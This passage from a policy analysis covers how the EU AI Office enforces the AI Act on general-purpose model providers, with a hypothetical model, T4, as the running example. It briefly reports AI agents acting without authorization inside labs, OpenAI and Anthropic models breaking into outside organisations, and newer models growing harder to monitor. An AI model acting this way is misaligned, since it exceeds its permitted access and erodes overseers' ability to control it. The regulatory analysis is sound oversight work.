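The work could also be divided between a public authority and developers. The authority would decide which outcomes are intolerable and set a few capability limits for them. For example, it could prohibit companies from releasing a model that lets untrained people break into well-defended networks unless they restrict access to it. Developers would propose the tests and the detailed tiers. Capability limits like this would sometimes be too strict or too lax, but officials could check compliance with them today.

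Setting numerical limits on harm would require long-term data on incidents, near misses and forecasts that can be checked against outcomes, which nobody has yet collected. It would also require measurements that are comparable across companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of this kind, covering the risk of AI agents acting without authorization inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

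## Who checks that providers comply

METR could work inside Anthropic and other leading developers only because the companies agreed. The European Commission's AI Office has not needed a developer's agreement since its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. As of early December, it had sent companies questions but had not announced any fines or findings of violations.

### From a question to a fine

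Enforcement normally begins with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission edition), the Commission can ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider is responsible for what they send. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, where both sides can clear up simple points.

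Suppose the AI Office wants to know how criminals managed to misuse the hacking feature of Tarnfield's model T4 in March 2028. It asks for the test records behind Tarnfield's claim that T4's safeguards work. Tarnfield sends summary scores but can't explain how its testers got them.

The AI Office could then test T4 itself. *Article 92*, in the Commission's edition, allows this if the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance. It also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, and in that case the Office doesn't have to request information first. Either way, it must consult the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, or by other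 technical means, including source code.

T4's filters would prevent evaluators from measuring its full abilities through the ordinary API. Article 92 seems broad enough to cover access to a version with few safeguards, like the one Tarnfield must give its own outside evaluators, but it leaves the detailed arrangements to secondary legislation.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can request three kinds of measure under *Article 93*, in the Commission's edition:

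- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Article 93 is oddly drafted. Its compliance clause omits Article 55, so the Commission has no express power to ask for, say, a proper system for tracking incidents. Read literally, the article also requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask Tarnfield to strengthen T4's filters, but not before it can ask for T4 to be taken off the market. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because the Commission may act only "where necessary and appropriate".

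A provider can also offer its own remedy during a structured dialogue. If Tarnfield promised to check the identity of everyone who uses the hacking feature, the Commission could make that promise binding and close the matter.

*Article 101*, in the Commission's edition, caps fines at €15 million for companies with a worldwide annual turnover of up to €500 million, and at 3 percent of turnover for larger ones. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the grounds are:

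- breaking the relevant rules of the Act, which include Article 55;
- ignoring a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested;
- refusing access to the model for an evaluation.

The Commission therefore doesn't have to go through every earlier step before imposing a fine. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer a request is punishable on its own. The Commission could also fine Tarnfield for a misleading answer, even if T4 turned out to be safe.

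Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that EU law gives the makers and sellers of other products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for any measure it takes. Unless the matter is urgent, it must first give the provider at least ten working days to respond. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

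Signing the Code doesn't remove any of these powers, but it gives the AI Office specific promises to check, such as bringing in outside evaluators. The Office first has to find out how a company that has not signed, such as Meta, meets Article 55. The Commission could fine a signatory over a broken promise only by showing that the company had broken the Act. Keeping the promises may reduce a fine.

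### The record since August 2026

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the requests were not as simple as the title suggested. In EU competition law, a company can decline a "simple request" without risking a fine. Articles 91 and 101 of the AI Act contain no such exception.

The Commission became blunter in September. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on the 11th, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

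On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told an interviewer that Europe was "well equipped" to deal with very capable models because the Act covers their whole life cycle (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The same day she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests were about security, external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models.

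The Commission's questions about security already include whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of, according to Constantin. But lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a test before release.

The AI Office also sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at outside organisations. Bot Mutiny reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests were part of the August round. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation, though the only known formal step was a request for information.

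The further questions in November covered the number of incidents, their effect on the EU, and what both companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The AI Office also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. The answers could matter well beyond these incidents, because both the Code and the companies' safety arguments depend heavily on monitoring.

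The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* refers to the AI Office's "first enforcement actions" but describes only requests for information. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will go no further. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened its first formal case, against the platform X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. But AI models change faster than platforms, and a decision that took two years would concern a model most customers had stopped using.

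### The people who can check

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Probably fewer than 40 can test a model, since safety work also includes reading reports and writing guidance. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps the Commission department that the Office belongs to. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

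If 15 companies had to follow the Code's safety chapter, which is the upper end of its chairs' estimate, the AI Office would have fewer than three safety staff per company. Those companies might have to send it about 30 routine updates a year on their most capable models, as well as reports on new models and incidents. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at one company. The AI Office could investigate a few cases in that depth, but not every model.

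The Scientific Panel provides expertise that the Office lacks. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work in academia, so they cannot replace full-time inspectors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model if a simple majority approves (31 votes if all 60 members vote). The Commission can respond by requesting information, evaluating the model, requiring the provider to take measures, or classifying a smaller model as having systemic risk. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, but it can't inspect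 or fine a company itself.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on the summer's incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and whether people can still monitor advanced models. The panel then contributed to the November questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. It is now planning work on evaluation methods and on the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess.

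People outside the AI Office can also bring it evidence, through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on models. The medical supplier could use that channel if Tarnfield refused to explain T4's limitations. A Tarnfield engineer could reveal that the company had left a failed test out of its model report, which the AI Office might never learn from requesting documents. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but many employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where those protections would probably be of little help.

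### A provider's own products

The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems when the system and its underlying model come from the same provider or corporate group, and over systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, according to Orrick. The original Act already gave the Office powers over systems from the model's own provider, but those powers were not exclusive and did not expressly extend to the rest of a corporate group.

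The AI Office therefore supervises Tarnfield's chatbot, as it does T4 itself. National authorities still supervise the hospital tool, which a separate company built on T4. They also supervise some systems regardless of who built the model. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists these as systems covered by the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, and systems used in the administration of justice or by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

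The change should make some investigations easier. If Tarnfield's chatbot contributed to a death, the same office would receive the incident report on the chatbot and hold the model report on T4. It would not have to get the evidence from an authority in another country, or agree with that authority on whether the fault lay in the model or the chatbot. But exclusive authority means that a national regulator can't step in if the AI Office is too busy, and the amendments gave the AI Office more to supervise.

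### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could do some of this work, but under the Code the company chooses its evaluators and will usually pay them. An evaluator that earned 60 percent of its income from Tarnfield would have a reason to avoid upsetting it.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published its response to their comments in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers the expertise and independence that the Code already requires. It reports that the experts suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The AI Office says the result is its current view and may change as the field develops.

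Scores would help the Office check a company's claim that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator, which can excuse it from outside testing under the Code. If the Office had already given six suitable organisations high scores, Tarnfield would find it hard to say that none existed. But if the standard were so strict that only two organisations in the world qualified for biological risk, many companies could truthfully say that nobody was available.

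Even a well-qualified evaluator learns little without good access. On 27 November the AI Office invited proposals on "embedded evaluation", ahead of an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* explains that this approach gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. METR's work at Anthropic was similar.

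The workshop will consider, among other questions:

- whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data and incident records;
- how long they should stay, and who settles disputes about widening their work;
- when a company may delay or redact their findings;
- whether a report should say what the company redacted and whether this affects the conclusions;
- whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period.

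The questions about redaction apply to METR's report on Anthropic, which is heavily redacted. Access to internal-only models would also cover the part of a developer's work where it is least clear that the Act applies.

The workshop can't require companies to admit evaluators, but Article 55 and the Code both call for methods that reflect the state of the art. If embedded evaluation became accepted practice, the AI Office could start to treat its absence as a weakness in a company's assessment, without any change to the law.

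### Self-declared compliance and legal uncertainty

Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the current checks are too weak. In an open letter to EU leaders, they say that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to independently verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

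The record supports much of this criticism. Companies calculate their own total training compute, choose their own risk tiers and write their own model reports. Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI or a regulator, detected the break-in by OpenAI's models. When the AI Office found the two companies' documents insufficient, it asked them for more.

The criticism seems to apply more to the AI Office's capacity, and to how it uses its powers, than to the Act. A false answer is punishable, the Code normally requires outside testing, and the Office can test a model itself. However, the Office has had that last power only since August and has not announced using it.

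The AI Office could check a company's declared total number of training operations without repeating all of the company's work, by comparing the total with records of how many chips the company ran and for how long. If a company declared 9 × 10²⁴ operations but its records implied 3.6 × 10²⁵, four times as many, it would have to explain the difference.

Test results are open to spot checks too. Suppose a future Tarnfield model broke into 25 of the 50 simulated networks, enough for tier 3, but the company reported only 13 successes and 37 failures. Twelve of the reported failures would then be false. If the AI Office picked ten of the 37 at random and repeated the tests, the chance that it would pick none of the false ones is:

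(25/37) × (24/36) × … × (16/28) ≈ 0.009

So ten tests would expose the deception about 99 times in 100, provided the model again succeeded wherever it had succeeded before. The Office would need the same version of the model and equally good tools. Spot checks also wouldn't help if the company's tests were badly designed. That would require evaluators who can design better ones.

Technology companies have complained of burden and legal uncertainty, as CCIA Europe and Meta did when the Code appeared. So far, enforcement is known only to have required providers to answer questions, since the Commission has not publicly required anyone to change or withdraw a model. Carrying out the duties can also be expensive, but the Code makes some allowance for smaller firms and less capable models.

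The complaint about uncertainty has better support. Companies have no harmonised standard to follow, and the European Commission is deciding case by case whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. Before the July amendments, the Commission consulted companies and others about the Act and found that missing standards and guidance could jeopardise some of the Act's key provisions. That finding mainly concerned high-risk systems, and legislators postponed the rules for those. Providers of general-purpose models also lack standards, but legislators did not postpone the rules for them.

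The two complaints are compatible. If a duty is vague and nobody tests whether companies meet it, a cautious company may spend far more than it needs to, while a careless one files a thin report and gets no response. A published decision in even one case would show companies that the AI Office verifies what they tell it, and would give them their first official example of what Article 55 requires in practice.
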